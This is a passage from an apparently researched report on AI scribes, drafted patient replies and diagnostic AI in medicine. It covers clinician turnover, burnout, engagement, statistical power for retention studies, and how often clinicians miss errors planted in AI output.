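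Something other than paperwork may explain why physicians who did less of it were more likely to leave. Physicians who are about to leave may wind down their practice, and so have fewer messages to answer. Melnick and colleagues excluded each leaver's last three months to limit this effect, but some people start preparing to leave earlier than that. Leavers also had 66% of their available appointments filled, compared with 78% for physicians who stayed. Pay in this network depended on productivity, so physicians with few patients may have left because they earned too little. Melnick and colleagues also suggest that physicians who work quickly in the electronic health record may find it easier to get another job.

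The study included only 32 departures, so it could have missed a moderate effect of note-writing time. But *Association Between Electronic Health Record–Based Nursing Workload and Turnover* found a similar result among 432 hospital nurses, 84 of whom left. Those who left spent a median of 257 minutes per shift in the record, compared with 261 for those who stayed. The two groups differed more in experience. Those who left had held their license for a median of one year, compared with three years for those who stayed.

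The clinicians who save the most time may also not be the ones most likely to leave. In *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), the physicians with the largest measured time savings had spent relatively long on documentation before using the scribes. In New England, such physicians were no more likely than others to leave.

Clinicians' satisfaction with the electronic record may affect retention more than the time they spend using it. Melnick and colleagues cite a national survey of 6,880 physicians in which those dissatisfied with their electronic record had 57% higher odds of intending to leave their job within two years. An AI scribe could improve retention by making the work more pleasant, even if it saves little time. However, the survey measured only the intention to leave.

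### Other reasons for leaving

An AI scribe can only prevent departures that are related to documentation. In SullivanCotter's survey, 9% of clinicians had quit a health care job in the past year, and job-related factors drove nearly 60% of those departures. The rest presumably included retirements, family moves and other events that software is unlikely to affect.

This limits how much we should expect AI to reduce turnover. Suppose 7% of clinicians leave each year, 60% of them for job-related reasons. To bring turnover down to 5%, an AI scribe would have to prevent nearly half of the job-related departures. Job-related reasons include pay, staffing, schedules and managers.

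Managers seem to have a large effect on whether clinicians stay. According to Pennic, KLAS found that dissatisfaction with leadership was the top reason clinicians gave for planning to leave, apart from personal reasons such as retirement. Nurses said they lacked support for the extra duties that staff shortages had created, and physicians said leaders ignored their input. Another survey that Melnick and colleagues cite, of 1,310 outpatient clinicians, found that work culture explained 17.6% of the variation in burnout, while use of the electronic record explained only 1.3%.

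The effects of leadership and software are hard to separate. Among the clinicians in the KLAS report who planned to leave, those who blamed leadership were also the least satisfied with their record system. Poor software may make clinicians think badly of the executives who bought it, in which case a good AI scribe with proper training could improve their opinion of their leaders. Or clinicians who distrust their executives may judge everything about the workplace more harshly, and may see the same scribe as a way to get more visits out of them. KLAS's work centers on record systems, so it has some interest in concluding that better ones keep staff.

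Scribes may also help one hospital recruit from another without keeping more clinicians in medicine. Lee said that job applicants now ask whether Permanente has this kind of technology, and Boose expects clinicians to start treating it as a standard part of the job. A hospital that adopts a scribe early might lose fewer doctors to its neighbors. The advantage disappears once the neighbors have one too, unless the scribe also leads clinicians to retire later or stay in clinical work.

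### How AI could drive clinicians out

AI could also increase turnover, for example by making clinicians fear for their jobs. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) anxiety and nurses’ turnover intention during healthcare digital transformation*, Zhu, Zang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 404 nurses at four hospitals in Jiangsu Province, China, between March and June 2026. They measured AI anxiety with a 20-item questionnaire that covers fear of replacement and worries about learning to use AI and the technology itself. They also asked the nurses about fatigue and their intention to leave.

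Nurses with more AI anxiety were more inclined to leave. The direct association was 0.530 in standardized units (0.394 to 0.664), after adjustment for fatigue, age, department and professional title. If two nurses were equally tired but one scored a standard deviation higher on AI anxiety (about 18 points on a scale from 20 to 140), she would score roughly 1.4 points higher on the turnover intention scale, which runs from 6 to 24.

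Zhu and colleagues also used mediation analysis to test whether fatigue could explain part of the relationship. In their model, AI anxiety makes nurses tired, and tiredness makes them want to leave. They estimated the link from anxiety to fatigue at 0.611 and the link from fatigue to turnover intention at 0.489. Multiplying the two gives an indirect association of 0.299, and adding the direct association gives a total of 0.829.

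These numbers can't show that anxiety causes nurses to want to leave, because Zhu and colleagues measured everything at once and chose the order of events themselves. Tired nurses might instead become more anxious about learning a new system, and then want to leave. The correlations in the paper are 0.543 between anxiety and fatigue, 0.756 between anxiety and turnover intention, and 0.693 between fatigue and turnover intention. A simplified calculation from these three figures, without the adjustments for age and job, compares the two orders:

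| Assumed order | Indirect association | Direct association |
|---|---|---|
| AI anxiety → fatigue → intention to leave | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Fatigue → AI anxiety → intention to leave | 0.29 | 0.40 |

Both versions reproduce the three correlations exactly, so the data don't favor either one. If anything, the indirect path is stronger in the reverse order. Nurses who have already decided to leave might also view the hospital's new technology more negatively.

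Poor working conditions could also raise all three scores. A nurse on an understaffed ward may be tired, anxious about having to learn another system, and eager to leave, whether or not AI has changed her job. The researchers mostly can't adjust for such conditions because they did not measure them. To do better, they would have to survey nurses before a hospital introduces AI, measure fatigue some months afterwards, and then count who leaves. Ideally, they would do the same at hospitals that have not introduced it.

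The survey also has no information on whether the nurses used AI. A nurse who has read alarming news about AI but never used it could score as high on AI anxiety as one who works with it every day. Zhu and colleagues recruited a convenience sample, so the results may not apply to other nurses, even in the same province. The average score for turnover intention was 15.55, nearly identical to the 15.50 in a large survey of nurses in Jiangsu that used the same questionnaire. This gives no sign that AI anxiety has made nurses more inclined to leave overall, though the two samples may differ in other ways.

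Few studies are comparable to the Jiangsu study. Zhu and colleagues say earlier research on nurses and AI almost exclusively examined whether nurses accept, understand and use it. They cite a survey across 48 Chinese public hospitals in which 42.8% of nurses intended to leave, mainly because of poor work-life balance, lack of sleep and limited career prospects. Hospitals had trouble keeping nurses even without AI anxiety, though it may add to these problems.

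Clinicians who fear that AI will replace them may be right. If an employer uses AI to cut jobs, the layoffs count as turnover even though nobody chose to leave, and the remaining staff may start looking for safer work. Studies of AI and retention should therefore count resignations and layoffs separately. Combining them could hide a fall in resignations, and counting only resignations would leave out the jobs AI eliminated.

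Loss of control is another possible reason to leave. SullivanCotter found that physicians' commitment to their employer depended most on trust in their clinical discretion, fair pay and working conditions free of friction. An AI scribe could reduce friction without limiting a doctor's decisions. Software that recommends treatments or predicts how long a patient should stay in the hospital might feel more like interference, particularly if the doctor has to justify each disagreement. This is an inference from physicians' general views on discretion and would need to be tested with AI tools.

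Scribes may also increase physicians' workloads. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) studied 1,868 physicians at a large academic network who got access to a scribe at different times. After getting access, physicians spent less time on notes but had five or six more appointments a month and about three more visits in the two most complex billing categories. The paper reports that billed work rose by about 20%, but its figures, 35 extra units on a monthly average of 226.8, give an increase of only about 15%.

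The increase in visits is more than double the roughly two a month that Rotenstein and colleagues found. Neither result shows that anyone left because of the extra visits, since Aslim and colleagues measured adoption, working time, visits and billing. But extra visits could cancel out the relief a scribe provides.

The effect on retention probably depends heavily on whether the extra work is voluntary. The Cleveland Clinic did not require clinicians to see more patients in exchange for the scribe, according to MedCity News, and neither did any of the five systems in Rotenstein and colleagues' study. Some physicians may welcome more visits, as their bonuses often depend on billed work, and the New England clinicians who left their jobs tended to have emptier schedules. An employer that raises everyone's target after buying a scribe could get a very different result. Researchers studying retention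 should record such targets, or they might blame the software for the effects of a management decision.

### How large a study would have to be

Departures are rare enough that even a valuable effect is hard to detect. Suppose that 7% of clinicians without a scribe leave in a year, compared with 5% of those who have one. These rates are illustrative, though 7% is close to the yearly average at Stanford (about 6.5%) and somewhat above the 5.1% in New England. The number of clinicians needed in each group is approximately:

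**clinicians per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two turnover rates. The factor 7.84 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists and an 80% chance (the study's "power") of detecting a real one. With rates of 7% and 5%, the sum in square brackets is 0.0651 + 0.0475 = 0.1126, and the squared difference is 0.0004. The study would therefore need to follow about 2,200 clinicians per group, or 4,400 in total, for a year. Researchers would expect about 154 departures in one group and 110 in the other.

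The required number rises steeply as the effect gets smaller, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The table compares several cases, assuming the yearly rates stay the same throughout the two-year study.

| Yearly turnover without and with a scribe | Length of study | Clinicians per group |
|---|---|---|
| 7% and 5% | 1 year | about 2,200 |
| 7% and 5% | 2 years | about 1,100 |
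| 7% and 6% | 1 year | about 9,500 |
| 7% and 6.3% | 1 year | about 20,000 |

The last row corresponds to 0.7 fewer departures per hundred physicians a year, the estimate based on Stanford's departures and the fall in burnout across six health systems. If that estimate is right, even a trial with 4,400 clinicians would probably miss the effect. Trials that randomly assigned whole clinics instead of individuals would need somewhat more clinicians than the table lists, because colleagues often leave for the same reasons.

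No randomized scribe trial has come close to being large and long enough to show whether AI scribes affect how many clinicians leave. The UCLA trial enrolled 238 physicians for two months. If 7% of physicians leave each year, we would expect about three departures across all three groups. In the Wisconsin trial, which followed 66 practitioners for 24 weeks, we would expect about two. These trials could measure exhaustion because every participant has an exhaustion score, but they had almost no departures to compare.

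Rotenstein and colleagues followed 1,809 adopters and 6,772 non-adopters for a year, which would give a roughly 90% chance of detecting a fall in departures from 7% to 5%. But adoption was mostly voluntary, so a difference in departures might only reflect which clinicians signed up.

Health systems could solve this by choosing at random who gets an AI scribe first, which is practical when they can't train everyone at once. The Cleveland Clinic brought more than 4,000 clinicians onto its scribe in four months. If it had randomly chosen half of them to wait a year, it would have had nearly enough people to detect a fall from 7% to 5%, using employment records it already keeps. But about 2,000 clinicians who might have benefited would have had to wait, and some of them might have left for a hospital that already had a scribe.

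## Engagement when writing becomes checking

AI also changes the work of the clinicians who stay. A doctor with an AI scribe writes less and reviews more, and she is still responsible for every sentence she signs. The change may leave her less tired without making the work more engaging. Clinicians generally report that scribes help them engage with patients, but researchers have hardly measured whether they stay engaged when checking drafts.

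### What changes in the job

An AI scribe does most of the typing, and clinicians no longer have to remember a visit until they have time to write it up. Clinicians in Duggan and colleagues' pilot said their notes still took work, but that they no longer had the difficult task of writing one from scratch.

In exchange, the clinician has to compare the draft with what happened during the visit, remove anything wrong or unnecessary, and add what is missing. Somebody also has to configure the software. In the New York study of drafted replies, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, refining the model's instructions raised use of the drafts from 12% to 20%.

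Decision support adds more formal tasks, which the opinion piece *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026) calls "verification work". When the software flags a patient as likely to deteriorate, the clinician often has to look up the underlying data, acknowledge the alert and record whether she agrees, even if she had already reached her own conclusion. Some hospitals also track how often clinicians override the software, so clinicians may feel that they have to explain themselves more when they ignore a recommendation than when they follow it. They still make the final decision, but disagreeing takes extra work.

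How AI affects a clinician's sense of purpose probably depends on which task it takes over. *The New Social Image* (2026) draws on job-design theory to argue that AI can make work less meaningful by taking over the tasks that define a person's professional identity. Many doctors would say that diagnosis defines their professional identity, but few would say that about typing notes. An AI scribe should therefore do less to make their work less meaningful than software that proposes a diagnosis. Some doctors will be exceptions because they do their thinking as they write the assessment, and a finished draft takes that away.

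Clinicians may also feel less ownership of the result. In the experiment reported in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), participants who analyzed a case file with AI felt about as much control over the decision as those who read it unaided, but less ownership of the result in every version of the AI workflow. A clinician who signs an AI draft is in a similar position, except that she is also legally and professionally responsible for it.

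### Engaged with patients or with drafts

The usual engagement questionnaires would not show that a doctor had become more engaged with her patients and less engaged with reviewing AI drafts. *The relationship between transformational leadership, work motivation, and engagement among nurses*, a study in Jordanian hospitals, lists the items of one questionnaire, in which nurses rate statements about the job as a whole, such as "Time flies when I am at work". A doctor who enjoys her patients more but skims her drafts with growing boredom could score higher than before.

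The most direct measurement of engagement comes from a study of an AI scribe that predates current language models. *The impact of nuance DAX ambient listening AI documentation* (2024) compared 99 clinicians in 12 specialties who enrolled to use the scribe between March and September 2022 with 76 matched colleagues. Engagement rose among the users and worsened among their colleagues, though the researchers describe the rise only as a positive trend. After-hours work in the record got significantly worse, and productivity and patient experience showed no significant benefit. The users may have felt more engaged despite having no more free time, or they may have been keener on the tool to begin with, which matching can't fully correct for.

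Later studies have mostly measured professional fulfillment, which is related to engagement but also covers satisfaction. In both the Wisconsin trial and Mass General Brigham's survey, fulfillment barely changed while exhaustion or burnout fell. This would make sense if scribes mainly remove unpleasant work and add little that is rewarding.

Evidence on engagement with patients is more favorable, though it relies on clinicians' own impressions. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, a study of physicians and psychologists, 66% reported less fatigue with the scribe, and participants generally felt that their consultations had become more attentive. Researchers who already survey clinicians about their attention to patients, as Olson and colleagues did, could easily add questions about the drafts, such as how absorbed clinicians were in the last note they reviewed and whether they were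 looking for errors or just trying to finish.

### Whether the work has only moved

Sucharitrak calls the shift from writing to overseeing "displacement of burden". Clinicians benefit from it only if the work removed exceeds the work added, wherever in the team the added work falls. The argument can be written as a simple sum:

**net relief = work removed − work of checking − work of dealing with unused outputs**

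One of Sucharitrak's examples is a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, but it scored 0.63 in an independent test. Staff have to investigate the false alarms such a model produces. Another example is automated prior authorization, which may save insurers work but create appeals for clinicians to handle.

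These examples show that displacement can happen, but not how common it is. Sucharitrak wrote the review alone, did not conduct it systematically, and calls for studies that track where the checking ends up. The framework also fits almost any result unless researchers measure both the work removed and the work added.

How an AI scribe affects physicians' documentation time depends largely on what it replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a pilot in which physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section for each adult patient with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one, so replacing the human scribe moved work onto the physician. At another emergency department, which compared an AI scribe with standard documentation, physicians spent 28% less time documenting during a shift with the AI (2 minutes 45 seconds, against 3 minutes 50 seconds).

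Clinicians can also skip the added work of checking. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, cite a study in which the median time to complete a rehabilitation discharge summary fell from 23 minutes to 10. Yet 9 of the 11 summaries sampled for safety contained at least one error that a therapist had to verify. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, 56 health professionals who regularly used generative AI estimated that it saved them 26 minutes of documentation a day. They also said they checked about 70% of its outputs line by line, so part of the saving presumably came from not checking the rest that way. A study that reports a large time saving should therefore also show that clinicians checked the outputs.

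### Drafted replies to patients

Patient messages are a good test of the displacement argument because the record system logs what clinicians do with each AI draft. Staff in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that their median response time was 331 seconds when they started from a draft and 355 seconds when they wrote from scratch.

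For every 100 drafts shown, staff used about 19 and saved just under eight minutes in total. If they spent six seconds on each of the other 81 before deciding to write their own reply, that saving would be gone. The software also produced drafts for messages that never received a reply, and any time spent on these would reduce the saving further. The true saving may also be smaller if staff used drafts mainly for simple messages, which are quick to answer anyway.

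*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* studied 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health and found a similar drawback. Physicians given AI drafts spent more time reading messages and no less time replying, and their replies were longer.

Even so, clinicians often feel relieved. *A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout* reports that in the 2023 Stanford pilot, clinicians' average task load score fell from 61.3 to 47.3 with no change in reply time. The pilot had no control group, so expectation may account for some of the drop. But the physicians in San Diego valued the drafts as a compassionate starting point, and editing a kind reply to an angry patient may be less draining than composing one, a benefit that measuring time alone would miss.

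There is little sign here that easing physicians' work adds to support staff's. In a longer messaging pilot that Wang and Wang describe, AI drafts saved support staff 23 seconds per message and clinicians only 3. But support staff's total workload could still grow if a clinic responds by routing more messages to them.

A Dartmouth study prompted the stronger claim that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at one rural health system. They set aside 144,000 for training models and tested drafts on a few hundred messages. Software compared each draft, sentence by sentence, with the reply a clinician had written to the same message. The models did not draft replies for live patients, and nobody timed any editing.

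The best commercial model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, covered 43% of what the clinicians had written, but only 20% of its text matched theirs. The researchers combined the two figures into a score of 0.26 and concluded that its drafts would reduce editing by about 26%. Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, told Dartmouth that a clinician who has to edit 75% of a message may spend more time than it would take to write it. He guessed that drafts would bring a substantial benefit only if that share fell below 30%. By that estimate, even Gemini's drafts would bring little benefit.

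However, the score probably exaggerates how much clinicians would edit. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored only 0.24. Clinicians answer the same message in different ways, and a doctor may be happy to send an accurate draft that she would not have written herself. Burdick also said that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. So it remains unknown how often editing takes longer than writing. The study used models from 2025, and drafts from newer models may need less editing.

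The content of the drafts may matter more for engagement than their length. The table shows the share of replies containing each element, for clinicians and for three small AI models given minimal guidance.

| Element of the reply | Clinicians | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Medical planning | 19% | 82% |

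The drafts rarely contained questions and nearly always contained an assessment. Clinicians may ask fewer questions in everyday practice than these figures suggest, because some in the study had a list of such elements in front of them as they wrote their replies. But *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, which examined drafts for primary care doctors, also found that the drafts often lacked appropriate follow-up questions.

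In one of Dartmouth's examples, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI suggested a change in diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. To correct such a draft, clinicians have to notice the missing question, which takes more skill than typing a reply. They may find this interesting when they have enough time, but with 40 messages waiting, it is easy to accept a plausible draft without looking for what it left out.

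### Radiology

When AI marks suspicious areas on a scan, the radiologist still reads the image and now also has to deal with the software's marks, so the work doesn't change from writing to checking. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) compares two large Chinese surveys with opposite findings on whether this kind of AI is associated with more burnout or less.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, Liu and colleagues surveyed 6,726 radiologists, of whom 3,017 used AI. Burnout was somewhat more common among users (40.9%, against 38.6% of non-users), and it increased with the amount of use. The difference came mainly from exhaustion. The risk was higher among users with a heavy workload or a low acceptance of AI. Fang and colleagues surveyed radiologists and technologists at 68 public hospitals and found that radiologists who had used AI for longer were less burned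 out.

Both results could be right if radiologists find AI tiring at first and helpful once they know how it behaves. But Fang and colleagues could also have got their result because radiologists who disliked the software stopped using it or left, so that the long-term users were those it suited. Neither survey followed the same people over time.

The association in Liu and colleagues' survey could have other causes too. Overworked departments have the most reason to adopt AI and use it heavily, which would make burnout rise with AI use even if the software did no harm. Low acceptance of AI could also be a result of burnout as well as a cause. In *Radiology Residents' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, residents with symptoms of burnout had 89% higher odds of worrying that AI would replace radiologists, and 23% lower odds of considering it useful. As with AI anxiety among nurses, a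 single survey can't show which came first.

AI could plausibly add to radiologists' strain. Some radiologists now explain in their reports why they disagree with the software's false alarms. They may also be more afraid of a lawsuit if they miss something the AI marked, since some hospitals keep its findings permanently on the images. If AI takes over the normal scans, radiologists could spend all day on difficult ones, without the easy cases that give them a rest and remind them what healthy anatomy looks like.

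Data on working time also provide little clear evidence of the expected relief. Parikh and Lexa cite a review of 48 studies of AI in medical imaging. About two thirds of the studies that measured time found a reduction, but the reviewers found no significant effect when they pooled comparable studies. More than half of the 48 studies had declared or potential conflicts of interest.

### Experiments on motivation

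*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments that tested whether working with generative AI makes people less motivated. The 3,562 participants, who were not clinicians, did office tasks such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and then did a second one alone.

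Participants produced better work on their first task, which they did with AI. When they moved on to a task without it, their intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%, Fortune (2025) reports. They also felt more in control without the AI, according to Dataconomy (2025).

These results concern what happens after people stop using AI, so they don't show that reviewing a draft is boring. The closest parallel in medicine might be a doctor who uses an AI scribe in clinic and then has to write her hospital notes herself, which she may find duller than she used to. The experiments were also short, and clinicians may adjust over months.

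Two other experiments, also with non-clinicians, looked at the AI-assisted work itself. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), participants' intrinsic motivation averaged 4.08 for creative work done with AI and 4.93 for creative work done without it. In *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, 2026), 470 people either wrote their own personal goals or received goals that an AI had derived from their reflections. The AI's goals were better by standard criteria, but people felt less ownership of them. Two weeks later, 46.6% of those who received the AI's goals had acted on at least two, compared with 72.8% of those who wrote their own.

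Unlike a poem or a personal goal, a visit note is something many clinicians would be glad never to write again. The results probably apply better to work that clinicians see as their own, such as a treatment plan or a difficult conversation with a patient. If they do apply, a clinician might follow up an AI's plan that she approved less diligently than one she devised herself. Chi's experiment is a reason to test this with clinicians, but it isn't much evidence that it happens.

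### When clinicians welcome the trade

Clinicians might reasonably reply that they would rather check than type, as long as they can choose when to use the tool and nobody fills the saved time with more patients. The scribe studies partly support this. Participation in Olson and colleagues' study was voluntary, and burnout fell. Liu and colleagues found that burnout was highest where AI use coincided with low acceptance or a heavy workload, which also fits, though this finding has the same problem of cause and effect.

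But voluntary studies mostly describe the clinicians whom the tool suits. In the emergency department with the 28% saving, physicians used the scribe in only 11.2% of eligible visits, and the top tenth of users accounted for 70.5% of that use. We can't assume that the other physicians would be as satisfied if their employer required them to use it. Clinicians who are free to ignore an output may also still have it on their screen, as the unused drafts in New York show. A hospital that wants to give clinicians a real choice could let them turn drafts off, or generate drafts only for messages where a draft is likely to help.

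Managers decide how to use the time AI saves. Modi recommends putting some of the gains back into staffing and clinicians' well-being, and Wang and Wang want hospitals to record where the time goes. Some clinicians have no say in this, including insurance reviewers who work to quotas. For them, the time saved may just bring the next case sooner, so they would do more checking with no more rest.

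## How well clinicians catch AI errors

When researchers plant errors in AI output, clinicians often miss them. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, primary care physicians overlooked about two thirds of the faulty replies they reviewed. Wrong AI suggestions have also lowered the accuracy of radiologists, and of physicians who had taken a course in judging AI output. Evidence from everyday practice is much thinner. Reviewing AI output doesn't always improve it. In a Google study, physicians' edits made an AI system's diagnoses worse more often than better.

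### What checking involves

To catch an error in an AI draft, a clinician has to notice that something needs checking, then compare it with evidence from outside the draft, such as her memory of the visit, the patient's chart or a drug reference. If the two disagree, she has to decide that the software is wrong.

Any of these steps can fail. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at UC Davis Health in which an AI scribe's draft included an instruction for a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the physician's plan. A physician who skims such a note may miss the error because the sentence reads like the correct ones around it. If she reviews the note in the evening, she may no longer remember exactly what she recommended. If aspirin came up in the conversation, she may not notice that the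 draft has turned a remark into an instruction. If she is unsure, she may trust the software over her own memory because it recorded the visit.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured where checking of AI output fails, but in programming rather than medicine. Their 36 participants were aged 19 to 35 and had at least basic skills in the programming language Python. Each completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent, which writes and changes code by itself. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests did not reveal. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

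The table shows how far they got in the 71 attempts that involved a silent defect.

| Stage reached | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without such targeted checks, bringing the total to 28 of 71 (39%). Most failures came early. Nearly everyone checked something, but in 23 attempts they only reran an existing example or asked the agent in general terms to check its own work. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total but ignored them. Rerunning the example could not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have shown it immediately. In five other attempts, participants saw a result that revealed the defect but did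 not understand it.

Participants who knew more about programming fixed more of the silent defects, with beginners fixing 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect, since they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts where they left the defect in place.

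Clinicians know far more about medicine than these participants knew about programming, and they have often met the patient. But they face the same difficulty with omissions. A careful reader can question a wrong dose because it is written in the draft, but to notice a missing symptom, the clinician has to work out for herself what the draft should contain, which is much of the effort the draft was meant to save. Omissions are also common. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* identified weaknesses in information gathering in 37% of 139 AI-drafted replies to general messages.

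Rare errors are also hard to catch because each correct draft gives the clinician some reason to read the next one less carefully. When time is limited, this can be a sensible choice. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one regular AI user described checking the system's work at first, then leaving the work to it once it seemed to be doing a good job. But a wrong draft usually looks as finished as a correct one, so the clinician has no cue to slow down again.

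### Errors in drafted replies

Biro and colleagues' simulation is the most direct test of whether clinicians catch errors in messages. It used 18 drafted replies and included 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

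PCMED Project found that its 20 physicians missed, on average, about two thirds of the erroneous drafts, and only one dealt with all four errors. For each erroneous draft, seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent it without edits, while the others who missed the error changed something else.

The physicians nevertheless liked the drafts. Of the 20, 95% found them helpful, 90% found them trustworthy, 75% found them safe and 70% found them accurate, while 80% found working with them less mentally demanding than working without them. They may have been judging the whole set, in which 14 of the 18 drafts were fine. But a physician who sent a child with ketoacidosis a message about stomach viruses, and still finds the drafts safe, has no reason to check more carefully next time.

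The simulation is only weak evidence that omissions are harder to catch than visible errors. Fifteen physicians missed the ketoacidosis and at least 13 missed the misspelled drug name, but with 20 participants this difference could easily be chance. The consequences differ far more than the detection rates, because a pharmacist may well recognize the misspelled drug, but the message about the child may reach the parents without anyone else looking at it.

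Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' attention may have declined because most drafts were correct. If so, physicians could miss a larger share of errors in practice, where errors may be rarer. In the simulation, 22% of the drafts contained a significant error, compared with 7% in Mass General Brigham's study of drafted replies.

There are also reasons to expect physicians to catch more errors in practice. The patients in the simulation were fictitious, so mistakes could not hurt anyone. In real clinics, physicians may know the patient, and they can ignore the draft. In the live pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. Biro and colleagues also had no comparison group of physicians who wrote replies without AI, and some of the 15 might have missed the ketoacidosis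 anyway. The simulation therefore shows that physicians are unreliable at catching such errors, but it doesn't measure how many errors the drafts caused.

### Wrong diagnostic suggestions

Researchers were studying automation bias in medicine well before language models. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease consultations, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

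*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment on how experience affects clinicians' ability to catch AI errors, a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, they also saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

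| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. When the suggestion was correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not have told which radiologists would catch an error.

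The gaps in the table probably overstate the harm from incorrect suggestions, because correct suggestions may have raised accuracy above what the radiologists would have achieved alone. The experiment also used a simulated product with a 30% error rate. Users would soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong that often, although they might trust a more accurate one more than they should.

A more recent randomized trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether physicians trained in AI are still vulnerable to its errors. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Between June and August 2025, they diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. Half received ChatGPT-4o's recommendations unaltered, and the other half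 received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. All were free to ignore the recommendations and use other sources.

Three physicians scored participants' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

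These averages seem to cover all six cases. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, the loss in those cases was about twice as large, at 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been even larger.

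The trial shows that physicians can still be misled by wrong advice after a 20-hour course. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also can't show whether they would have done better without AI, since both groups had access to ChatGPT.

Physicians can also trust AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some with conventional resources only. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who had only conventional resources. So physicians gained almost nothing from access to a tool that was better at these cases than they were, either because they rejected its answers or because they didn't know how to prompt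 it.

Some researchers think automation bias may be less of a problem outside experiments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, some physicians saw patients who had used a chatbot before the consultation. The researchers tried to tell these physicians' notes from those of colleagues who worked without the chatbot, and did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans, and call this compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt what the AI had written.

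That conclusion seems too strong. A physician who copies a correct diagnosis writes much the same note as one who reaches it independently, so we would also expect similar notes if the chatbot was usually right and physicians usually followed it. The result is reassuring about how physicians practiced overall, but automation bias matters when the AI is wrong, and the comparison did not examine those cases separately.

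### Errors in scribes' notes

In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, 31 physicians at UC Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in the summer of 2024. They assessed 356 of the drafts for errors and rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it.

| Type of error | Share of drafts | Share of drafts with a serious error of this type |
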